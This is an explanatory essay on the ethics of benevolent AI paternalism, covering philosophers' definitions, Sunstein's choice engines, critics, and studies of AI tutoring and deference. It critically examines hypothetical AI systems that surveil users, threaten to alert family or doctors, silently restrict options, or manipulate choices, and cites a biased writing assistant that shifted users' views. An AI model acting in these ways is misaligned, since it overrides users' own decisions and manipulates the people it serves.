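# Whether people accept benevolent AI paternalism and being watched over for their own good

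## What it means for a machine to act for someone's own good

Benevolent AI paternalism is the use of AI to guide, watch over or overrule people for their own benefit without their consent. Moral philosophers have long asked how far anyone may interfere with adults whose choices put only themselves at risk. AI adds a newer problem, because machines record daily life in detail and can act on what they record. Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" describes a world in which machines improve and protect human lives, and readers still disagree about whether he was sincere.

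*Paternalistic AI*, a blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, an ethics centre, gives the example of a thirty-year-old who comes home from a stressful day at work and takes a long bath. After half an hour, alarms sound and the phone rings, because sensors in the home have alerted the family to an unusually long bathroom visit. Later, when the same person goes to the kitchen for a glass of wine, a smartwatch message says that they also drank wine on previous days, that this is very bad for their health and that it may affect their life insurance. It tells them to put the wine back in the fridge and go to bed, or the system will notify their family and their doctor.

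### Paternalism, requested help and the protection of others

*Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and the actor does it only because they believe it will serve that person's welfare, interests or values. Autonomy here means governing one's life by one's own judgment and standards, which is different from having many options.

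Dworkin finds the first condition, that the act limits someone's liberty, the trickiest. If a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, she acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she has limited his liberty. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophy paper, widens the condition to include interference with a person's decision-making. This version suits machines better because they shape decisions far more often than they block them.

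Consent separates paternalism from help that someone asked for. If the wine drinker had set the watch to send a reminder after two evenings of drinking, the same message would be a service. Consent can also be missing even if nobody has refused, for example because people do not know that their bathroom contains sensors.

Motive also matters, because people often interfere with one person to protect another. In his 1859 essay on liberty, John Stuart Mill argued for what philosophers now call the harm principle, that society may exercise power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill exempted children. He thought people should reason with a neighbour who was making a mistake, and could persuade or even entreat him, but should not compel him or threaten "visiting him with any evil in case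 he do otherwise". Mill's principle therefore allows the warning about the wine but not the threat to tell the doctor. If the drinker picked up the car keys, the case would change, because drunk drivers endanger other people.

### Soft paternalism, hard paternalism and nudges

Soft paternalism means interfering only when a choice is not voluntary or informed. Mill's test case was a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) states the same limit, that interference can be justified only if a choice is not substantially voluntary. Hard paternalism means overruling a voluntary, informed choice for the chooser's own good, so a hard paternalist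 would sometimes keep the man off the bridge even if he knew about the damage.

The bathroom alarm could be read as soft paternalism. Someone who has fainted in the bath isn't making a choice, and sensors that cannot distinguish fainting from soaking might reasonably prompt a check. But a check would start with a message to the bather, and the family would be called only if the bather didn't answer. In the story, the family already knows. The wine is harder to read as soft paternalism. An adult who remembers the previous evenings and wants another glass is making an informed choice, so stopping them would be hard paternalism, unless they had forgotten, say, that they were taking a drug that reacts badly with alcohol.

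The Uehiro Oxford Institute asks whether any of this changes if the person is eighty. A greater risk of falling would strengthen the case for checking on someone during a long bath, but it would not show that a wish for wine is confused. The institute worries that people treat the two cases alike, because a common stereotype of old people as likeable but forgetful and fragile arouses pity, which leads to paternalism.

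Much guidance doesn't overrule anyone. A nudge, for example, changes how options are presented in a way that shifts behaviour but leaves every option open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the idea famous, gave examples such as a cafeteria with the healthy food at eye level, or a pension scheme that enrols employees automatically and lets them leave easily. Their definition also excludes significant changes to economic incentives, so a fine is not a nudge. They called the approach "libertarian paternalism". Dworkin questions the word "paternalism", because a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty, and he suggests that "benevolence" would do as well.

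The objection that nudges interfere with people is stronger for nudges they never notice than for labels. In one experiment that Dworkin describes, workers paid more for their coffee when a painting of a pair of eyes hung above the office coffee pot, though most of those questioned had either not seen the painting or not connected it with paying. The painting helped the coffee fund, but the same technique could be used to improve the drinker's health. Sunstein has since extended the idea of nudging to AI "choice engines", which would recommend or steer choices to suit a person's own interests.

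### Six steps from informing to overriding

The events in the scenario differ considerably in how much control they take from the person. Six steps cover most of what a machine can do.

| Step | What the machine does | In the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Presents a fact | The reminder about wine on previous days and the note about life insurance |
| Advise | Recommends an action | The suggestion to put the wine back and go to bed |
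| Nudge | Changes how options appear, leaving all of them open | Nothing; a default shopping list without wine would be a nudge |
| Alert someone else | Passes a concern to another person | The family learns of the long bath |
| Restrict | Removes an option or attaches a penalty to it | The threat to notify family and doctor |
| Override | Blocks or reverses a decision the person has made | Nothing; a fridge that locked itself would override the choice |

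Alerting someone else, also called escalation, means that an AI system passes a concern about a user to a human, such as a reviewer, a relative, an emergency service or the police. Escalation doesn't formally restrict what the user can do, but it tells someone else about the concern and often gives them a reason to step in.

The threat is the hardest item in the table to classify. It mentions an alert, but it influences the drinker before anyone else is told, by attaching a penalty to the glass of wine. Because of that penalty, it isn't a nudge. It doesn't physically prevent the drinking either, so "restrict" fits only in the sense of penalizing it.

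Public health has a similar scale, the "intervention ladder", described in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling*. *Assessing support for mental health policies*, a Canadian study that used the ladder to classify policies, lists eight rungs, from lowest to highest: doing nothing or merely monitoring, giving information, enabling a choice, changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives, restricting choice and eliminating choice. Higher rungs need stronger justification. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also holds that public health programmes should not try to coerce adults into healthy lives. Its example of the top rung, the compulsory isolation of patients with infectious diseases, protects other people, so Mill could have accepted it.

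The ladder fits machines in the home imperfectly. Its makers had whole populations in mind, so it has no rung for telling a relative about one person. It also puts monitoring at the bottom, because a health ministry can monitor a population by keeping statistics. In the scenario, monitoring means sensors that track how long someone spends in the bathroom, and every later step depends on them.

*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) raises a more basic objection, that the ladder treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy when some increase it. The paper proposes a ladder with two sides, one for each effect. The same caution applies to the six steps, because they rank how far the machine goes, which is only part of what makes an intervention right or wrong. A blunt reminder may help someone keep their own resolution, and an unwanted call to a parent can hurt more than a locked cupboard.

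### Whether a machine can be a paternalist, and what its user agreed to

Dworkin's third condition refers to what the paternalist believes, and a smartwatch has no beliefs about anyone's good. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that the definition needs only a small revision, because an AI health app pursues a goal and its preset numerical target for health stands in for a view of what is good for the user. Kühler concludes that the app itself is the paternalist, even where an insurer requires people to use it. He compares it to an older child told to look after a younger one. The parents gave the order, but the child does the interfering. The comparison may overstate the app's independence, since Kühler also accepts that people outside it set its target. Which party counts as the paternalist makes little difference to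 the bather, whose family gets the same call either way.

Kühler's discussion of consent matters more in practice. People install health apps deliberately, which looks like agreement to whatever the apps then do. But suppose an app detects a probable food intolerance and silently drops certain foods from its suggested meals. The user may never have agreed to that. Kühler compares this to inviting a friend to make suggestions about your life. You could still complain if the friend hid good options from you because he thought they wouldn't benefit you.

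Personal agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, have made this gap an everyday matter. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots agents, previously reserved for a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, within the accounts a user has connected. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a rival agent that also helps proactively, with each person deciding how much access it gets. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that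 both products can access emails, logins and calendar events.

An agent that waits for approval before seeking a refund is giving requested help. But an agent with access to someone's receipts and calendar could notice how often they buy wine, and if it can send email, it could tell their doctor. Whether the person consented to that by connecting their accounts is Kühler's question again, with much higher stakes than a missing recipe.

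### What "benevolent" assumes and leaves open

Calling a system benevolent assumes that it aims at the good of the person it acts on, but it may still be wrong about the facts. The call about the bath was a false alarm, a warning about a danger the person was not in. Kühler points to a less visible kind of error: a numerical standard of health may suit some groups of people badly, so that well-meant advice is wrong for them without anyone noticing.

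A machine may also be wrong about what is good for someone. Dworkin separates interfering with a person's means from interfering with their ends. On the more modest view, which allows interference only with means, we may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float down, but not one who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. Kühler argues that a health app cannot draw this distinction because health is its only goal. It cannot weigh a shorter life against a pleasant evening. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as those who might have the standing to define flourishing, but does not choose among them.

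The line about life insurance is the most suspicious part of the watch's message. If an insurer supplies the watch because sober customers cost it less, the message no longer meets Dworkin's third condition, since the customer's welfare is not the only reason for it. The advice might still be good, but the customer would see the same words whether or not the insurer stood to gain. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how advertisers, platform operators and developers can shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives, and notes that similar interventions can differ morally depending on whose interests they serve.

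### Acceptance and justification

Surveys and experiments can show whether people accept such treatment, since acceptance is a matter of attitudes and behaviour. It is harder to test whether they would accept it if they knew how the system works, how often it errs and who profits. Whether the treatment is permissible is a moral question, and it may not be settled even if people accept the treatment and would still do so with that knowledge.

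Kühler's meal-planning case, slightly extended, shows how the answers can differ. A user likes the app and follows its menus, so she accepts it, but she does not know that it has dropped cheese. If she found out, she might object because she would rather have cheese and an occasional stomach ache, which would show that her acceptance rested on ignorance. She might instead approve, but people could still disagree about whether the app was justified. On the contractualist view that Dworkin describes, interference is justified if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation, and her approval counts in the app's favour. A Kantian, who puts respect for an adult's rational agency first, can reply that the choice was hers to make and that nobody asked her.

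Refusal is no more reliable a guide. A soft paternalist would grab the man at the bridge by the arm even if it made him furious.

There is also evidence that people are more likely to approve of a nudge when they like its goal. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, left-leaning respondents supported nudges when the example served a liberal agenda and opposed them when it served a conservative one, and right-leaning respondents did the reverse. Acceptance still matters in practice, because a system can't protect people who resent it enough to switch it off or evade it. But *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of humanlike AI, warns against treating satisfaction as autonomy, because a person who has gradually handed over their judgment may be entirely content. It looks instead at whether the person had real alternatives, decided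 for their own reasons, and could have disagreed.

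## The case for machines that steer people towards better choices

The main argument for letting machines steer people is that it would improve their lives. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, has developed it in three papers on AI, beginning with *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024). People often lack information about what they are choosing. They also have biases, such as present bias, which means giving too much weight to immediate costs and benefits and too little to later ones. Both problems produce internalities, which are costs that people's present choices impose on their future selves, such as the lung damage a smoker has at sixty from cigarettes smoked at thirty. AI could give each person the information they lack and correct for their particular biases. It could do this by recommending rather than forbidding, so everyone would stay free to choose something else.

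Over time, Sunstein has given more reasons for keeping that freedom. At first he stressed that different consumers care about different things. His *Brave New World?* (2024; published in a law journal in 2025) adds that AI can help people while preserving their autonomy, and his *Liberal AI* (2026) adds respect for their dignity. By "autonomy" he seems to mean mainly that people keep their options, which is less than self-government.

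### From labels to choice engines

Most consumer protection treats everyone alike, and Sunstein gives evidence that this can backfire. A central purpose of calorie labels is to help people with poor self-control, but the labels seem to affect other people more. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. So a label could make the average diet healthier and still do more harm than good, if the people who changed were already eating well and the others only felt ashamed.

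A choice engine would instead start from information about the individual. Sunstein's simplest example is a laptop buyer who gives a maximum price, a maximum weight and a minimum battery life, and gets a shortlist. This needs no AI, and it isn't paternalistic because the buyer asked for the shortlist. The engine becomes paternalistic when it corrects for what the buyer would otherwise do, for instance by marking as "Best For You" a car the buyer would never have considered.

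Sunstein also describes stronger choice engines for pension plans. A moderately paternalistic engine would display "are you sure?" and require several clicks before an employee could pick a high-fee plan. A highly paternalistic one would block the plan. The term "choice engine" therefore covers everything from advice to restriction. He favours a high degree of freedom but calls this a presumption, which large enough welfare losses could overturn.

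### Two drivers and one efficient car

Sunstein's main example is fuel economy. An invented case shows the kind of loss he hopes personal advice could prevent. An efficient car costs $2,000 more than an ordinary one but would save a buyer who drives a lot $3,200 in fuel. If future savings count the same as money today, the efficient car would leave the buyer $1,200 better off. But present bias makes the buyer count only half the saving, $1,600, which is less than the extra $2,000, so they refuse the car and miss out on the $1,200.

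Another buyer drives very little and would save only $800. The efficient car would leave them $1,200 worse off, so they are right to refuse it. The table gives each driver's loss compared with their own best choice.

| Policy | Heavy driver loses | Light driver loses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Everyone must buy the efficient car | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Personal recommendation, if followed | $0 | $0 | $0 |

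A label giving the average saving wouldn't solve the problem. The average for these two drivers is $2,000, exactly the extra price of the efficient car, so both would expect to break even. An engine that had their mileage could recommend the car to the heavy driver and advise the light driver against it.

The last row applies only if the heavy driver takes the advice. Each heavy driver who ignores it loses $1,200, and a mandate costs each light driver the same amount. Buyers therefore lose less in total under the recommendation as long as fewer heavy drivers ignore it than there are light drivers. If 100 buyers are split evenly, the recommendation is better even when 40 of the 50 heavy drivers ignore it. But if 90 of the 100 are heavy drivers, the mandate is better once 11 of them ignore the advice.

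Economists disagree about whether real buyers make this mistake. In *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2021) studied what happened when carmakers corrected the fuel-economy ratings of about 1.6 million vehicles. Prices of the affected models fell by 1.2% (just under $300), according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Car Buyers Seem to Undervalue Fuel Economy*. The researchers inferred that buyers treat a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. The invented buyer, who counts 50 cents, is more far-sighted. Another paper, announced in Resources for the Future's *Car Consumers Undervalue Fuel Cost Savings, Valuing Present Costs Over Future Gains* (2021), put the figure at around 29 cents.

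Sunstein acknowledges contrary studies, in which buyers change their choice of car when petrol prices change, as attentive buyers would. Rin Futara notes in a research presentation that most estimates of how buyers value fuel assume the same fuel saving for every buyer of a given vehicle and ignore any link between how much people drive and what they buy. Such estimates can show that buyers undervalue fuel on average, but a choice engine would need to identify which buyers do.

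### Mill, Hayek and the better-informed machine

Mill's harm principle would seem to rule out much of this steering, at least once it turns into compulsion. Sunstein's *Hayekian behavioral economics* (2021) reads Mill's central argument for the principle as one about knowledge. An ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else" about their own life, whereas a society that overrules them relies on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly against central planning, because no planner could gather the scattered knowledge that people have of their own circumstances. Hayek wrote that if there were omniscient men, there would be "little case for liberty".

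If the case for freedom of choice rests on the chooser knowing best, it weakens when someone else knows better. Mill's officials could only make assumptions about drivers in general, whereas a choice engine could have a particular driver's mileage, the local price of petrol and a record of the cars they regretted buying. It could easily have better information than the buyer on the narrow question of which car will cost less to run.

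Sunstein disagrees with Hayek's remark about omniscience and doubts that Hayek believed it. Hayek also wrote that he did not want readers to think his defence of liberty rested on expediency. But Sunstein's first reason for freedom of choice, that tastes differ, is open to the same challenge, since an engine that had learned everybody's tastes could allow for the differences without asking anyone to choose. He would then need another reason, such as that people may need a way out because the engine could be mistaken or dishonest, though that is still an argument about welfare. Or choosing for oneself may matter apart from the results, and Brendan McCord's reply to Sunstein, Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, starts from that idea.

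### Conly's case for coercion

Some philosophers and lawyers think Sunstein is too cautious. Sunstein's *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) describes three camps in the debate. Coercive paternalists favour mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists, including Sunstein and Thaler, favour nudges such as reminders and automatic enrolment. Antipaternalists accept at most "boosts", which improve people's own ability to choose, for example by teaching them statistics.

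The review judges the camps by their effects on welfare, so which one it favors depends on the facts. Nudges often have significant advantages over coercion when people differ, but the argument for coercion gets stronger when all or most people err. When people differ but are well informed and free of bias, it makes sense to leave them alone. In the car example, a mandate looks better as the share of heavy drivers rises, and nobody would need to intervene if the heavy driver took the whole $3,200 into account.

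The philosopher Sarah Conly argues for coercion in *Against Autonomy*. She imagines sitting next to someone who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If he refuses to believe her warning, she will grab his arm, and she thinks any sane person would call it cruel to let him drink out of respect for his decision. Conly argues that many everyday choices are essentially the same, because people seriously harm themselves through errors in thinking that information doesn't correct. Smokers had heard the warnings, but about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants shrink their portions, raise compulsory savings and limit personal debt.

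Conly calls nudges "the worst of both worlds" because they exploit people's biases, which fails to respect their capacity to reason, and still leave the bad option in place, so many people take it. Her test is a cost-benefit analysis that includes how people feel about being controlled. In the previous section's household, this reasoning might favour a fridge that locks over a watch that sends messages. But Conly is defending laws passed by an elected government, and her argument gives a private company no authority to lock anything.

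Conly denies that coercion is disrespectful, since it isn't insulting to judge someone's abilities accurately and respond to them. *Against Paternalism*, a reply to her book, answers that a person who throws my cigarettes in the bin over my protests does not respect me, even if I had been trying to give up. The antifreeze case doesn't settle the disagreement, because a soft paternalist would stop the man too. He doesn't want to drink antifreeze, so he is close to Mill's traveller on the damaged bridge. Conly still has to show that a smoker who has read the warnings is in the same position.

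### Deciding what counts as a bias

Conly answers that being informed is a matter of degree. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet know well that this raises their risk of serious injury. Defenders of helmet laws say these riders don't really appreciate the danger, because they can't vividly imagine life after an accident. Conly thinks no neutral account of "informed" can settle whether this is right, so she gives up on drawing a moral line between soft and hard paternalism.

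The economists Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, reach the opposite conclusion from much the same difficulty. They argue that planners who cannot say what an informed and unbiased person would choose have no good reason to think they can improve on people's own choices. Sunstein's position is more vulnerable to this problem than either of those positions, because a choice engine is supposed to move people towards exactly what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased.

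It is hard to tell from the heavy driver's choice of car whether they are biased. Suppose this buyer counts the full $3,200 but values the ordinary car's seats and acceleration at $1,300. Refusing the efficient car then leaves them $100 better off. A salesman would see no difference between this buyer and the one with present bias, since both turn down a car that would save them money. An engine that attributed every such refusal to bias would give this buyer bad advice.

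Sunstein proposes to find out which choices are better by studying choosers themselves. He asks what people choose when irrelevant changes in presentation don't sway them, when they are informed, when they choose actively instead of drifting into a default, when they are free of a bias such as present bias, and when they consider everything that matters. For example, if some employees make the same pension choice whether the form asks them to opt in or opt out, their choice may be a guide to what would suit colleagues whom the form does sway. This approach is sensible because it bases the standard on people's own decisions, not on an official's idea of a good life.

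Rizzo and Whitman respond to the question about informed choosers by asking, "Informed about what?" You need to know something about what a person wants before you can know which facts matter to them. Informed people's choices also aren't always a good guide to what uninformed people would want. People who understand finance tend to have higher incomes, so their decision to save more may be a poor model for someone who needs the money this month.

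Biases can also cancel out. Someone with present bias puts too little effort into a project whose benefits are years away, but overconfidence about the result may raise their effort to roughly the right level. Curing the overconfidence alone would leave them worse off. People also err in different directions. In one study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29% of participants put too much weight on present money and 37% put too much on future money, so a nudge to save more would be wrong for many of the 37%.

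Personal data would help with some of this. Rizzo and Whitman's strongest complaint is that government policies have to treat very different people alike, and choice engines are meant to avoid that. An engine with a year of someone's bank statements might find that they already save too much. Rizzo and Whitman also mention a dieter whose rule is to eat dessert only at weekends. An observer might think this person constantly breaks the diet, but an engine with enough data could detect the rule.

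More data won't settle which of two conflicting wishes should count. If the wine drinker wants another glass at ten in the evening and regrets it at seven in the morning, a longer record will show the pattern more exactly, but it can't show that the regret is right. Rizzo and Whitman make the same point about people who are patient on one occasion and impatient on another, because the inconsistency could be resolved either way. Sunstein grants that the idea of an internality assumes that a person is the same self now and in ten years, and ought to care about both the present and the future self. He adopts that assumption but warns that too much patience can make people miss out on good things.

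In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein's standard for a good nudge is that it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". This rules out a machine that imposes its designer's taste in cars, but it helps less with wine, because the drinker judges the choice differently the next morning.

Experiments don't always separate bias from preference either. In a study that Rizzo and Whitman describe, Allcott and Knittel told people what they could save on fuel in vivid terms, such as trips to Hawaii, and quizzed them to make sure they understood. The information had no detectable effect on the cars they bought. They may have cared more about styling and legroom, or they may have forgotten the figures by the time they bought a car, or never trusted them. Sunstein is impatient with efforts to find a rational excuse for every apparent mistake, and he has a point, since people do sometimes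 ruin their lives through plain error, but this experiment doesn't show whether the buyers were making a mistake or following their preferences.

His argument is therefore most convincing when the person has stated a goal and the mistake is about facts. If a buyer asks for the car that will cost least over five years, an engine can calculate this better than they can. The argument is much weaker when the engine has to decide whether a pleasure is worth its drawbacks.

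### When the designer profits

Sunstein names three dangers. A choice engine might be too coarse, relying on little more than age and income. It might have biases of its own, and researchers have already found some human biases in language models. Or its designers might be after the customer's money.

The last danger is the most serious, because knowing someone's biases is as useful for exploiting those biases as for correcting them. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It produced ten techniques, including showing buyers even more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the full price. Sellers can already use such techniques on a large scale. According to the British government's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm*, selling online lets businesses personalize and optimize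 almost every part of their dealings with customers.

A dealer who earns more on the efficient car could recommend it to the light driver as "Best For You". The driver would have trouble detecting the bias, because other buyers would get different recommendations and there would be no common standard to compare them with. A misleading label on a showroom car is the same for every buyer, so a journalist or a regulator can check it.

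Sunstein's safeguards are mostly legal. He would update consumer protection law for AI and have regulators examine choice engines for deception and manipulation. He would also borrow rules that others have proposed for pension plans, including limits on hidden fees and on "dominated" options, which are worse than another option in some respect and better in none. He leaves open whether designers should count as fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. The Conversations with Tyler interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) also covers the argument for a right not to be manipulated.

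These rules would stop a good deal of cheating. A pension plan with the same investments as another but higher fees is worse for everyone, so a regulator can ban it without knowing employees' tastes. Neither car in the example is dominated, though. The efficient one costs more but uses less fuel, so the best choice depends on the driver. An engine could disclose every fee, offer no dominated options and still treat a driver's liking for acceleration as a bias, perhaps because its owner earns more on the other car. A fiduciary duty would go further by forbidding that motive, but even a loyal adviser has to decide what is good for the client.

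Openness about the engine's assumptions would come closer to an answer. Sunstein suggests that an engine could show when each cost will fall due and let people decide whether to include harm to others, such as carbon emissions. It could also show people the biases it suspects. The heavy driver would see the $3,200 and the mileage used to calculate it, and would be asked whether the seats and acceleration are worth more than $1,200 to them. The buyer, rather than the engine, would then decide whether the choice reflected a bias or a preference.

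The drawback is that this relies on the buyer's attention, which was already limited. Some people would rather not think about fuel costs, and Sunstein argues that respecting people includes respecting a decision not to choose. A buyer who understands how the engine ranks cars and tells it to pick one has asked for help, but someone who never learns that it treats their taste in cars as a bias hasn't agreed to that.

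## The case for leaving people to choose for themselves

Even if a choice engine worked as Sunstein hopes, and the heavy driver ended up $1,200 better off by taking its advice, two objections would remain. The first is that people learn to judge by choosing, so a driver who always follows the engine's advice will become less able to manage without it. The second is that steering adults for their own good is disrespectful, even if it happens only once and does their judgment no harm. Experiments can test the first objection, because it is a prediction about what will happen to people, but they can't confirm or refute the second, which is a moral claim.

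### Choosing as practice

Apart from his argument about who knows best, Mill defended freedom of choice because choosing develops people's abilities. He wrote that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only in making a choice, and that the mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". A man who lets the world pick his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation, while one who picks his own has to observe, foresee, gather material for the decision, decide, and have the self-control to stick to it.

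Sunstein notices this side of Mill, remarking that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic". Brendan McCord, in an essay for the Cosmos Institute, complains that Sunstein then addresses only the epistemic argument. A buyer who follows a recommendation engine may get a better car, McCord says, but she hasn't weighed the alternatives or worked out what matters to her. Doing this once has a trivial effect, but if she does it with every important decision for ten years, she will no longer have the judgment that would make opting out worthwhile, even though she can still opt out whenever she likes.

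McCord explains the loss by separating agency, the capacity to get what you want, from autonomy, which includes deciding what to want. Sunstein asks whether an engine improves welfare and whether it keeps options open. McCord thinks both questions measure agency, so an engine could do well on both while its user's autonomy declined. If the wine drinker kept the smartwatch for several years, the messages might be annoying at first, but later the drinker might count an evening as good if the watch had stayed quiet. This might feel like self-improvement, and perhaps it would be, but the standard for a good evening would now come from the watch. McCord calls such a change "constitutional drift".

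McCord expects the drift toward deference to reinforce itself. The more reliably an engine outperforms its user, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less practice the user gets at choosing. People who had deferred for years to an engine that served their interests would also be badly placed to notice when it started serving someone else's. McCord adds that Sunstein uses only half of Hayek's argument. The local knowledge that Hayek valued comes from people dealing with uncertainty and living with the results, so if machines handled the uncertainty for them, there would eventually be less knowledge for the machines to collect.

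McCord also draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who imagined at the end of *Democracy in America* a guardian power that was "absolute, detailed, regular, far-seeing, and mild". It would look after people's pleasures and watch over their fate. Tocqueville thought it would resemble a father's authority if its purpose were to prepare people for adulthood, but it would try to keep them in childhood. He wrote that it "does not destroy, it prevents things from being born." His comparison suggests that a useful test of guidance by machines is whether people are supposed to outgrow it.

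This argument rests on the psychological claim that practice improves people's choices and lack of practice makes them worse. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, cites a finding consistent with the claim about practice. People tend to demand more for giving up a thing than they would have paid to get it, but this "endowment effect" shrinks as they gain experience of trading. The finding doesn't show that practice at trading makes people better at other kinds of choice, such as choosing a career.

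### What happened when students lost their AI tutor

McCord's best evidence about disuse is a randomized trial that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. It involved nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam question closely matched a practice problem.

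The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some used their textbooks and notes. Others used OpenAI's GPT-4 through a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used a tutor version of the same model, which had the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. The table shows the estimated average scores out of 100.

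| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Chat interface | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with the textbook group, students with the chat interface did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with the tutor version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The chat group's exam gap was about five points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one point to ten.

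Bastani and colleagues think the students used the chat interface as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT-4 answered correctly only 51% of the time. The exam loss was not detectably larger on questions whose matching practice problems were ones where GPT-4 had often made reasoning errors, but there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did extra harm. The chat group didn't think they had learned less, and the tutor group thought they had done better in the exam, though they hadn't.

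GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. A more accurate model would mislead fewer students, but it would also tempt them to rely on it more, so it is unclear whether the exam loss would shrink or grow. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but both are older than current models.

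The trial supports McCord less than his summary of it suggests. He gives the 48% and the 17% but leaves out the tutor version, which shows that help from AI needn't damage learning. He also predicts that people with weak habits of deliberation will lose the most, but the researchers found little or no support for the differences between students that they had planned to test. The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what students had failed to learn that day rather than whether adults lose judgment they already have. The result fits better with his fear that a generation raised with choice engines will never acquire that judgment.

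McCord also cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants but believed they were working faster. Coding assistants have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The false belief is more relevant, because drift would be easy to miss if people are poor judges of how the help affects them.

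### Delegation and where the worry holds

People already delegate a great deal without becoming helpless. They use calculators, let an accountant handle their taxes and take the antibiotic the doctor picks, which can free up time for decisions they care about more. Nobody could deliberate over every purchase. Koralus concedes that too many decisions can paralyse people, which also reduces their agency.

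Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, help show which kinds of delegation are harmless. They say that autonomy within a particular domain, such as diagnosing patients or managing money, requires both competence and values that are really one's own. A programmer who relies on an AI assistant may become worse at writing code alone, which is a loss of autonomy in that domain. But the loss may not matter if the programmer and the assistant together write better code than the programmer used to. The same goes for losing skill at mental arithmetic.

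Losing a skill matters more if the person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, especially since AI systems seldom show signs that they are about to fail. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, auditors who had worked mainly with support software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Losing a skill also matters if people will sometimes have to manage alone. Students who had used an AI tool to comment on each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once the researchers took it away.

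Buijsman and colleagues worry most about changes in values. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant biased towards one side. Their posts tended to follow the bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, and only 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people who can't become aware of a change in their values can't judge whether it fits who they are. A value that people don't know they have lost is also harder to recover than a lost skill, which they can often relearn. The experiment tested people soon after they had used the assistant, so the researchers are inferring that such shifts build up over years.

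A car buyer who lets software add up fuel costs is using it like a calculator. Asking it to decide whether comfortable seats are worth $1,300 is much closer to what McCord fears, because the answer depends on what the buyer values. His argument is convincing for choices of that kind and for people still learning to make them, but it is a weak objection to delegation in general.

Giving the machine a different job can also avoid some losses. Drivers who trust a self-driving car react more slowly when they need to take over, but Buijsman and colleagues report no such slowing when the person drives and the system only gives cues through the pedal and steering wheel. In a trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the scans separately, and either could refer the patient for more tests. Screening became more sensitive, and the radiologist kept practising the whole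 task.

### Questions in place of nudges

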